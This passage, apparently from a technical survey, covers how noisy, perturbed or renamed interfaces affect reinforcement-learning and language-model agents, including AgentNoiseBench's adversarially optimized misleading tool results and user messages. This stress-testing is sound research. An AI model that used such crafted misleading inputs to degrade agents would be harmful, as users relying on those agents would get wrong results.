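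The effect of a given amount of noise also depends on the task. In Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, noise with a variance of 1 lowered the scores of agents trained on 100 seeds only from −11.4 to −14.3. In Acrobot, a swinging two-link pendulum, agents that saw the screen scored about −200 at a variance of 0.002, whether they trained on one seed or 100. Without noise, their scores ranged from −84 to −128, so the noise hid real differences between them.

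Zhao and colleagues asked whether training with noise would help. They trained some agents without noise and others with noise at a level of 0.2 to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, then tested them at noise levels of 0.2 and 0.4. Each average return covers 12 agents and 20 episodes per agent.

| Noise in | Test level | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.2 | 2,522 | 3,036 |
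| Observations | 0.4 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Actions | 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Actions | 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Transitions | 0.2 | 3,134 | 3,225 |
| Transitions | 0.4 | 2,529 | 2,660 |

Training with noise clearly helped agents handle noisy observations and actions. Under transition noise, such as wind that changed at every step, agents trained with and without noise performed about equally well. Training with noise only slightly reduced the walking robot's performance in noise-free tests, but on some other tasks noisy observations made learning more likely to fail.

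Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of the PPO algorithm and found that those with higher training returns tended to be less robust. They tested the variants on five tasks, each with three kinds of noise and one change of setting, which gives 20 correlations between training returns and test performance. Seven variants are too few to establish most of these correlations individually, but 18 of the 20 were negative.

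### The Indoor-Training Effect

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that agents trained without noise can perform better in a noisy environment than agents trained in that environment. The name comes from a comparison with tennis, where a player might learn the basics indoors before playing in the wind.

They rebuilt three Atari games, *Pac-Man*, *Pong* and *Breakout*, as small grid games. Each had few enough states for a program to list them all and calculate the probability of moving from any state to any other. The researchers could then add noise to the probabilities themselves:

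P_δ(s_j | s_i, a) = (|S| p_ij + δ_ij) / (|S| + Σ_k δ_ik)

Here p_ij is the original probability of moving from state i to state j after action a, and |S| is the number of states. Each δ_ij is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread of 0.1 for low noise or 0.5 for high noise. Dividing makes the probabilities add up to 1, and multiplying p_ij by |S| keeps ordinary moves likely in games with many states.

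A transition that was impossible before now has a probability of roughly δ_ij / |S|, which is tiny, but there are many such transitions. As written, the formula also gives some of them a negative probability, which the code must correct in some way. If it sets negative probabilities to zero and the spreads are standard deviations, about 4% of steps lead to an otherwise impossible state under low noise and 17% under high noise. For example, a ghost might suddenly appear in another part of the maze.

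#### Two agents and 60 variants

Both agents were tested in the noisy game. The "Learnability" agent had also trained there, while the "Generalization" agent had trained in the original game, where ghosts still moved at random but only legally.

Most of the agents used no neural network. They kept a table with one value for each pair of state and action and updated it after every step. One of the two learning rules was Q-learning:

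Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The agent moves its old estimate a little way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α was 0.05. The other rule, SARSA, uses the next action the agent actually takes instead of the best one. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 agents. They built 60 variants of the games:

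| Game | Layouts | Versions of each layout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man* | 3 | 3 ghost behaviours at 3 noise levels, plus 2 versions with teleporting ghosts | 33 |
| *Pong* | 2 | 3 opponent behaviours at 3 noise levels | 18 |
| *Breakout* | 3 | 3 noise levels | 9 |

One of the three noise levels is zero, so 36 of the variants contain injected noise. The figure of 60 therefore describes the range of games in the study, not the number of cases where the effect appeared.

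On the hardest *Pac-Man* layout, the agent trained without noise outperformed the agent trained with noise under both low and high noise, with both learning rules and both exploration methods. It also did better against several kinds of ghost on the other two *Pac-Man* layouts, and as well or better in *Pong* and *Breakout*. The effect also extended beyond injected noise. Agents trained with randomly moving ghosts coped better with teleporting ghosts than agents trained with teleporting ghosts did.

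In some *Pac-Man* variants, however, the agent trained in the noisy game won. Bono and colleagues looked for the reason in the pairs of state and action that each agent had tried during training. They calculated

D = P_L + P_G

where P_L is the percentage of pairs that only the Learnability agent had tried and P_G is the percentage that only the Generalization agent had tried. On average, D was higher in the games where the agent trained with noise won. When noise took that agent to parts of the game that its rival never visited, the rival had no useful values for those states. When both had tried nearly the same pairs, the agent trained without noise did at least as well.

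The study also reports positive correlations between D and the advantage of training without noise. These correlations should be negative under the study's definitions, so the comparison of averages is better evidence.

Similar exploration explains why training without noise need not hurt, but not why it should help. It probably helps partly because a random jump makes the agent update an action's value using a state the action had almost nothing to do with, so an agent trained with noise needs many more games to average out the errors. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for its training environment if it keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. This benefit may therefore depend on limited training and a fixed learning rate.

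The games were also small, although Bono and colleagues report consistent results in *Pac-Man* when DQN's neural network replaced the table. The results for the walking robots were partly similar, since training with transition noise brought no clear benefit. But training with noisy actions helped the robots a great deal, so the effect does not apply to noise in general.

### AgentNoiseBench

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added noise to existing benchmarks for language-model agents in *AgentNoiseBench*. They studied records of people using agents and picked out ten common problems that were demanding to deal with. Five come from users: vague requests, contradictory requests, irrelevant details, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. The other five come from tools: failed calls, incomplete results, wrong results, misleading content and irrelevant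 content.

A language model writes the noise. To make the noise challenging, the researchers repeatedly adjusted that model's instructions θ to harm a strong reference agent as much as possible, subject to a solvability check:

θ* = argmax_θ L(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

G(x; θ) is the altered version of a message x, and L measures how much worse the reference agent A_ref performs with it. The check should reject noise that makes the task impossible. For example, if a tool reports the wrong price and the right one appears nowhere else, no agent can succeed, so we learn nothing about an agent from its failure. After this search, every model was tested with noise written under the same instructions.

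The tests covered 24 models. They used a quarter of the tasks in τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and in VitaBench, which covers deliveries, in-store services and travel. They also included 500 questions that require searching for several facts, and for these only the tools were noisy. Performance fell by 20.8% on average. The table shows the share of tasks that five of the models completed.

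| Model | τ²-Bench: clean | τ²-Bench: tool noise | τ²-Bench: user noise | VitaBench: clean | VitaBench: tool noise | VitaBench: user noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% | 56% | 78% | 47% | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 72% | 53% | 45% | 45% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 73% | 57% | 65% | 51% | 41% | 41% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 68% | 50% | 46% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 50% | 41% | 31% | 33% |

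Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They suggest that a model can often guess what a muddled request means from its general knowledge, whereas a tool may be its only source of facts about the task. The difference is large on τ²-Bench, but on VitaBench the two kinds of noise harmed most of these models' performance by similar amounts.

Failed tool calls did more harm than any other type of tool noise. Noise in the middle of a task usually hurt more than noise near the beginning or end, perhaps because the agent has by then stopped checking its assumptions about the situation but still has important decisions to make.

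Some of the study's other conclusions fit its detailed results less well. It describes contradictory requests as the most harmful user noise and vague ones as fairly mild, yet in the retail tasks every model listed did worse with vague requests than with contradictory ones. It also concludes that reasoning models are less robust in most settings because they tend to invent explanations for the noise. But with tool noise on τ²-Bench, turning on thinking mode reduced the relative loss from 32% to 22% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 35% to 25% for GLM-4.6.

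Adding noise to user messages sometimes raised scores. On delivery tasks, o3's score rose from 39% to 56% when users added irrelevant details. This increase is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the rewritten messages probably changed the task in some way other than making it harder. An average over all types of noise can hide such cases.

### AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes one piece of an agent's information at a time: the user's request, the procedure the agent should follow, context carried over from earlier conversation, or the descriptions of its tools. Each change removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error, which gives 12 families of changes. The table shows how they would apply to a programming task.

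| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | A required time limit disappears | An old, unrelated request appears | The request names the wrong branch of the code |
| Procedure | A required approval disappears | An obsolete procedure appears beside the current one | "Test before merging" becomes "merge before testing" |
| Earlier context | An error report disappears | Discussion of another project appears | A setting belongs to the wrong part of the program |
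| Tool descriptions | A required input disappears | Duplicate tools appear | The description misspells a tool's name |

A language model selected a suitable target and wrote the change. A second model checked that only the chosen target had changed, that the goal and the correct answer were the same, that a solution still existed, and that the task would run. Changes that failed any check went back for another attempt. If a change removed something essential, a simulated user could supply it only if the agent asked.

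Xu and colleagues took 25 tasks each from APEX-Agents, which contains professional work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon, which requires agents to use a range of software. Every model attempted each task once in its original form and once with each of the 12 changes, for a total of 300 altered episodes per benchmark. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon counts only complete success. The relative loss is 100 × (C − P) / C, where C is the original score and P is the score after the changes.

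| Model | APEX-Agents: original → altered | Loss | Toolathlon: original → altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
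| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model's score fell on both benchmarks, but a model's robustness on one was a poor guide to its robustness on the other. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score and lost the largest share of it. The number of tasks was small, so the results for individual models are quite uncertain. Developers have since released newer models, so the table does not show how well the current best agents cope with noise.

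Among the five models with detailed results for both benchmarks, altered procedures and redundant information did the most damage on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change.

For Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description reduced success by 21 percentage points, whereas adding a fake tool or removing a real one reduced it by about 5. A misleading description triggers no error message, so the agent gets no direct sign that anything is wrong. The changes also made the model use 73% more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) on average when it succeeded. A few episodes that became very long raised this average, while the median barely changed.

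#### The link with general capability

Xu and colleagues compared these losses with each model family's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 53 on the index and lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 52 and lost 46.6%. A developer therefore cannot rely on a general capability score to predict how an agent will handle faulty information.

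#### Thirty failures

The researchers also read 30 episodes in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had failed an altered task after solving the original. The model expressed no doubt about any value, conclusion or answer in 27 of them, and only passing doubt in two. In the last, it recognised a problem but gave up without asking the user or rechecking its sources. It never suggested that its instructions, context or tools might be faulty. The most common first mistake, in 13 episodes, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the final answer.

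In a separate example, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct method was to subtract the purchase multiple from the buyer's own multiple and apply the difference to the target company's earnings:

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

The altered context left out the buyer's multiple of 17.1, but it appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure and then calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, which is the purchase price. It could also have asked the user for the multiple.

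The audit covers one model and only its failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice a problem and recover. A model may also have doubts it does not write down. The audit does show that many of these failures came from trusting bad information without checking it.

### What a drop shows about training

Wang et al. and Xu et al. tested finished models and did not control which environments those models had trained in. A model's score may drop under noise because it trained only with reliable tools and clear requests, because it handles long texts poorly, or because the altered task is harder. The drop alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. To show that clean training environments cause the drop, researchers would need to train the same starting model with and without noise and compare the results.

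### Training language models under noise

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, made this comparison with the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3. Their reinforcement fine-tuning method, NoisyAgent, runs some of the model's attempts at each task in a clean environment. In others, another language model makes the user's behaviour vague, contradictory or long-winded, or makes the tools fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant results.

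The algorithm compares each attempt only with others of its own kind:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which is either clean or noisy. Suppose half the attempts are clean and half are noisy, and 60% of the clean ones and 20% of the noisy ones succeed. With separate groups, a clean success has an advantage of 0.8 and a noisy one 2.0. In a single pool, both would have an advantage of 1.2. Separate groups therefore give more weight to successes under noise, which are rarer.

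Training starts without noise. When the success rate in noisy attempts comes within 5 percentage points of the clean rate, the algorithm makes the noise more severe and applies it to more attempts, up to half of the total.

Chen and colleagues tested NoisyAgent on the original versions of τ²-Bench and VitaBench and on the noisy versions from AgentNoiseBench. Across six kinds of task and both model sizes, it scored 1 to 7 percentage points higher on the noisy versions than the same reinforcement learning method trained without noise, and 0.5 to 3 points higher on the originals. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed for the smaller model on delivery tasks.

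| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement training | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Clean and noisy attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Clean and noisy attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

The method has drawbacks. Scores could dip slightly when noise first appeared in training. On noisy retail tasks, the smaller model made 11.4 tool calls per episode, compared with 13.7 after training without noise, but it produced nearly twice as much text. It also produced about twice as much in the clean environment. Training also needs another language model to generate the noise.

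The test conditions closely resembled the training conditions. The training tasks came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and most of the noise types match those in AgentNoiseBench. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to handle the kinds of noise and task it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it would cope with unfamiliar errors.

When every training attempt was noisy, the model succeeded in 13.25% of noisy tests, compared with 16.00% after training on clean attempts alone, which resembles the Indoor-Training Effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled noise destabilises learning. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy attempts worked better than either, even without a gradual increase in difficulty. Bono and colleagues compared only the two extremes, so a mixture might also have worked better in their games than training without noise.

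## Tests that rename or reorder the interface

Noise can make a tool fail or give it a false description. In a permutation test, every tool still works and every description is true, but the labels or their order have changed. A permutation is a one-to-one relabelling. It gives each action a exactly one label σ(a), and no two actions share a label. The rules and rewards carry over:

P_σ(s′ | s, σ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

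r_σ(s, σ(a)) = r(s, a)

Any policy for the original environment therefore has a counterpart that picks σ(a) wherever the original policy picks a. Both earn the same return, so the best possible return is unchanged for an agent that knows σ. The definition also covers changes to inputs, such as a robot's sensor readings arriving in a different order.

A fair test either gives the agent the new labels or lets it discover σ by trial and error. In the grid example, an agent with no legend and no memory cannot tell that the "up" and "down" buttons have swapped, so its failure shows only that it lacked information it needed. Discovery takes time, since an agent with n buttons may have to try n − 1 wrong ones before it finds the one it wants. The episode must be long enough for this, and the mistakes must be reversible.

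### Agents with shuffled inputs

Inputs are easier to identify than actions because they keep changing as the agent watches. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, used this to build an agent that tolerates shuffled inputs. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and balance it. It received five numbers: the cart's position and speed, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the pole's speed of rotation.

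An ordinary network has separate weights for each input, so it depends on their order. Tang and Ha's agent instead passes every input through the same small network, together with the agent's previous action. For input i, this produces a key kᵢ, which helps to identify the input, and a value vᵢ. The agent then combines them:

m_j = Σᵢ w(q_j, kᵢ) vᵢ

Here q_j is a fixed query and w is a weight that depends on how well the query matches the key. Shuffling the inputs only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so m_j stays the same. The previous action helps because an input that changes right after a push on the cart is probably a speed.

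Shuffling the inputs reduced an ordinary network's average score from 593 to 38, while Tang and Ha's agent scored 472 before and 471 after. Their agent scored lower than the ordinary network on unshuffled inputs because it spends the first steps of each episode working out which input is which. When the researchers reshuffled the inputs every 25 steps, its score fell to 107 because it had too little time to identify them. The agent had never trained on shuffled inputs, so its tolerance came from the structure of the network.

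The method doesn't cover shuffled actions. Tang and Ha point out that an agent would need feedback, including rewards, to learn what each action does. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents this feedback, along with a memory that lasts across episodes. They illustrate the problem with a game of two levers in which the first lever usually gives more reward during training. An ordinary network with memory learns to pull the first lever at once, whatever rewards it receives. Their alternative applies one learning rule to every connection between an input and an action, so it cannot favour either lever until it has received some rewards. It performed better than the ordinary network when they shuffled observations and actions.

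### PIPE

A language-model agent usually doesn't have to discover its actions by trial and error, because its instructions list them with descriptions. Renaming them is then a test of whether the agent uses the list. *AgentRefine* had already tried this on a small scale in the household game ALFWorld, for example by changing "go to" to "move to" (*AgentRefine* (2025) also changed the environment to accept the new wording). Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, turned the idea into a general method called PIPE, short for Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation. It places a layer of software between the agent and an existing environment:

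1. The layer replaces the action names in the agent's instructions and in later observations. One version uses synonyms, such as "find" for "search". The other uses meaningless symbols, such as "z1".
2. The tasks and the descriptions of what each action does stay the same. Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the original meaning.
3. When the agent uses a new name, the layer translates it back and the original environment carries out the action.
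4. When the agent uses an old name, the layer returns an error.

Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments, six from the benchmark AgentBench and ten from another, AgentGym. The contrast was sharpest in AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop where agents can only search and click. The AgentLM and Agent-FLAN models in the table had been fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories. Gu and colleagues count the GPT models as not having had this training, though outsiders cannot check what OpenAI trained them on.

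| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |

With the original names, AgentLM-14b had the highest shopping score in the table. In most other environments, scores differed less between the sets of names. On database tasks, for instance, AgentLM-14b scored 38 under all three sets, although AgentLM-70b fell from 42 to 2 when synonyms replaced the original names.

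#### The agent that kept clicking

These agents can fail by repeating an action that the environment has just rejected. In one recorded episode from AgentGym's version of WebShop, an agent had to find a men's dress shirt, and its instructions listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions. It tried to choose a filter with "click", and the environment returned a message that "click" was invalid and that it should use "press". The agent's next action was "click" again, on a shirt size.

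Gu and colleagues counted how often agents used an action's old name after it had been replaced with a synonym. A fine-tuned Gemma3-4B model did so about 4 times per task in WebShop and 13 times per task in SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 0.4 and 0.15 times. An agent that reads error messages should make this mistake only once per action, so the repeated errors show a failure to adapt as well as a failure to read the instructions.

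#### Does renaming make the task harder?

New names could lower scores simply by making the tasks harder. Gu and colleagues reply that the scores of models without trajectory fine-tuning mostly held steady. GPT-5-mini was an exception, falling from 36.2 to 1.25 on AgentBench's WebShop with symbols, and from 21.9 to about 7 on AgentGym's WebShop with either symbols or synonyms. It never used an old name in AgentGym's WebShop, so its failure there had a cause other than remembering the old names. A drop under PIPE therefore does not by itself prove that an agent has memorised the interface.

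Names can also help a language model even when the formal task doesn't depend on them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 planning problems, then replaced every name with a random string. This makes no difference to conventional planning software, which treats names as arbitrary symbols. But GPT-5 solved 152 problems instead of 205, GPT-4.1 solved none instead of 20, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 instead of 245. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning when the names were meaningless. Replacing names with symbols therefore adds some difficulty for language models, though much less for the strongest of these three. Synonyms keep most of the meaning, so AgentLM-14b's fall to 4.4 with synonyms is stronger evidence of poor generalisation than its fall to 3.1 with symbols.

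The best control is the same model before fine-tuning, since both versions are tested on the same new names. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four models themselves to make this comparison on AgentGym. The table gives two of the models' scores for original names, synonyms and symbols, in that order.

| Environment | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 11 / 13 / 15 | 86 / 80 / 85 |
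| WebShop | Gemma3-4B | 28 / 12 / 16 | 86 / 51 / 75 |
| SciWorld | Qwen3-8B | 60 / 55 / 51 | 86 / 67 / 60 |
| SciWorld | Gemma3-4B | 48 / 42 / 42 | 82 / 53 / 51 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 46 / 47 / 52 | 51 / 37 / 38 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma3-4B | 8 / 7 / 5 | 31 / 11 / 5 |

On WebShop and SciWorld, all four fine-tuned models scored higher than their untrained versions whichever names were used, so they had learned something about the tasks that did not depend on the interface. In SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points with the original names, but by less than half that with new ones (12 points with synonyms and 9 with symbols). In ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised the model's score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by at least 10 points with new ones.

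Trajectory fine-tuning doesn't always cause a collapse like AgentLM's, since the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's performance hardly fell on WebShop. The two models differ in their starting point and training data, and Gu and colleagues did not test which mattered. They suggest that models memorise names when they must learn many actions from limited data. This fits SciWorld, which has 26 renamed commands, but doesn't explain AgentLM's failure on WebShop, which has two.

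#### Interface Reliance

PIPE takes the old names away. To find out which names an agent prefers when it has a choice, Gu and colleagues also listed the original name and a synonym for each action side by side, with both versions working. They ran every test twice, reversing the order of the two lists, because a model might favour whichever comes first. For each task k, they counted the agent's uses of original names, n_ori, and of synonyms, n_syn. Interface Reliance over K tasks is

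IR = exp( (1/K) Σ_k log[(n_ori,k + α) / (n_syn,k + α)] )

The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means no overall preference, and a ratio of 3 means the agent used the original names about three times as often as the new ones.

The logarithm stops one long episode from dominating the result. If an agent uses 20 original names and no synonyms in one task, then one synonym and no original names in another, the two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost all of it from the first task, whereas the formula gives √(21 × 0.5), or about 3.2.

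Fine-tuning on AgentGym raised Gemma3-4B's Interface Reliance in SciWorld from 0.88 to 7.69 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.53 to 2.65. AgentLM-70b scored 9.91 in AgentBench's ALFWorld, but the renamed words in that test were "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", the headings that organise each reply. Its score therefore reflects a formatting habit more than a preference for particular actions.

On AgentBench's WebShop, however, the two AgentLM models tested had Interface Reliance values of 1.00 and 0.93, even though renaming had sharply lowered AgentLM's scores. An agent may have no strong preference for the old names when both sets are available, and still fail when only the new ones are. The formula also gives exactly 1 for any task in which the agent uses neither set, so an agent that did very little can have a value near 1. For both reasons, Interface Reliance is best read alongside the scores under new names.

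The two measures can also guide training. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of AgentBench episodes, its score on database tasks at first rose with the original names but fell with new ones. Later passes narrowed the gap. A developer who watched only the original score could have stopped training when the model was most brittle. In SciWorld, the gap persisted through all eight passes.

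### Cross-interface consistency training

One remedy is to train on more than one interface. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that a coding model became more robust to new formats as its developers trained it on more templates for tool calls. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) similarly varies the information in training examples for tool use. But these methods score each example separately, so an agent can learn a different shortcut for each interface.

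Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, added a direct comparison between interfaces. Their method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), first replaces every name with a neutral one. A tool written as forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02), with its description unchanged. The method then makes an altered copy of this interface in three steps:

1. It gives every tool a degraded twin. The twin's description may mark it as slower or deprecated, or the twin may lack an argument that the task needs.
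2. It gives all the tools new neutral names.
3. It shuffles the tools and their arguments.

Because the method generates the copy, researchers know which tools match. They can therefore compare the agent's choices even though the correct call is written differently in each interface.

#### What the loss compares

At each decision, the agent gives a probability to every tool and to answering without one. Let p(a) be the probability of choice a under the neutral interface and p′(a) the probability of the matching choice under the altered one. The method measures their disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

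D(p′ ‖ p) = Σ_a p′(a) log[p′(a) / p(a)]

Suppose the agent chooses the forecast tool with probability 0.9 under the neutral interface and otherwise answers without a tool. If the probability of choosing the tool falls to 0.6 under new names, the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the probabilities match, it is zero. Training minimises

L = L_task + λ₁ D_rescore + λ₂ D_rollout

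L_task is the ordinary training loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two comparisons. For D_rescore, the method takes one response, changes only the tool names in it, and compares the probabilities at each decision. This assumes that the same reasoning suits both interfaces, which may be false once twins are present. For D_rollout, the agent therefore writes several new responses under each interface, and the method compares the average probabilities. A twin has no counterpart in the neutral interface, so p is close to zero there, and any probability the agent gives the twin brings a large penalty. Both terms adjust only the choices under the altered interface, with the neutral interface's choices as the reference.

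After training, a software adapter continues to translate the real tool names into neutral ones, so the agent never sees the originals.

#### Results on held-out changes

Tajdini and colleagues tested the method on 2,501 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model must call the right tool with the right arguments. They kept 13 types of change out of training. Seven add typos to the request or distracting tools to the list. The other six add a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct tool and give the familiar name to the worse one. These six also change which tools are available, so they go beyond a pure permutation. In one version of them the user asks for the cheaper or faster tool, and in the other the user only asks the agent to describe the tools first. The table gives the percentage of correct calls.

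| Model and training | Original tools | Typos and distractors | Cheaper or faster, requested | Cheaper or faster, not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B: standard, original names | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B: standard, neutral names at test | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B: altered interfaces | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B: altered interfaces and consistency | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 |
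| Qwen3.5-4B: standard, original names | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B: standard, neutral names at test | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B: altered interfaces | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B: altered interfaces and consistency | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 |

Averaged over the three kinds of held-out change, the full method raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15.5 points over standard training. Neutral names alone added 8.9 points, training on altered interfaces another 4.7, and the consistency terms the last 1.9. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be partly due to chance. The held-out changes were also partly familiar, since some of the training twins were described as slower. Both tools do the same job, so when the user states no preference, counting the more expensive one as an error is the experimenters'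 choice.

How the altered interfaces were built mattered more than the consistency terms. When the researchers trained the smaller model with one extra tool instead of shuffled twins, it chose correctly 70.8% of the time if the right tool came before its costlier equivalent and 16.5% if the right tool came after. The model had learned to rely on position because names were no longer informative.

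The method also fixed much of AgentLM-7B's weakness on WebShop. Renaming "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" had cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5, but after consistency training it scored 76.0 with the same synonyms. When the two original names were swapped, so that "click" meant search, the model scored zero both before and after training. This was a fair permutation because the instructions described each action correctly, as with the swapped buttons in the grid. The adapter avoids the problem by hiding misleading names, but it doesn't teach the agent to trust a description over a name.

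AgentLM-7B scored 75.7 behind the adapter before any consistency training. In Gu and colleagues' test, the same model scored 2.4 with the symbols "z1" and "z2", which are just as neutral. The cause of this difference is unclear, but a model's score with one set of meaningless names may not predict its score with another.

Results on other benchmarks were weaker. On τ²-Bench, the customer-service simulation, Qwen3.5-4B had a smaller gap between original and altered interfaces after consistency training than after standard training, but its scores were lower. With the original interfaces, it scored 68 on airline tasks and 57 on retail tasks, compared with 76 and 67 after standard training. The standard model also scored higher under every group of changes. On RoTBench, which corrupts the names of tools and their arguments, the model trained on altered interfaces without the consistency terms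 got 49.0% of the corrupted tasks right, and adding those terms reduced this to 39.7%. Consistency training may also lead agents to call no tool, because making no call under either interface is consistent. In the leaderboard tests without a stated preference, the consistency-trained model made no call on 388 more of about 30,000 altered requests than the standard model did.

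## Tests that change levels, layouts and physical parameters

An experimenter can change the setting instead of renaming an agent's actions, for example by giving the agent a different maze, a heavier body or a bowl in a new place. In the simplest test of this kind, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on one level of a video game and scored them on the others (*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, 2018).

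The game was a small version of *Zelda* with five human-designed levels. The player must fetch a key and leave through a door, and can kill monsters for extra points. The agents learned from the screen image for 60 million steps using A2C, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. Each score for a trained agent is an average over four training runs, with 30 test episodes per run.

| Training | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
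|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Level 4 only | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | 5.93 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 |
| A newly generated level every episode | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 |
| Maximum possible | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The agents trained on level 0 scored 6.97 out of 8 there but did worse than random play on three of the other four levels. Those trained on level 4 did worse than random play on two. A policy fitted to one maze may walk into the same wall for the whole episode in another, whereas a random player keeps moving and sometimes reaches a reward by chance. Agents trained on four levels mastered all four but scored only 1.91 on the fifth, so four levels were few enough to memorise.

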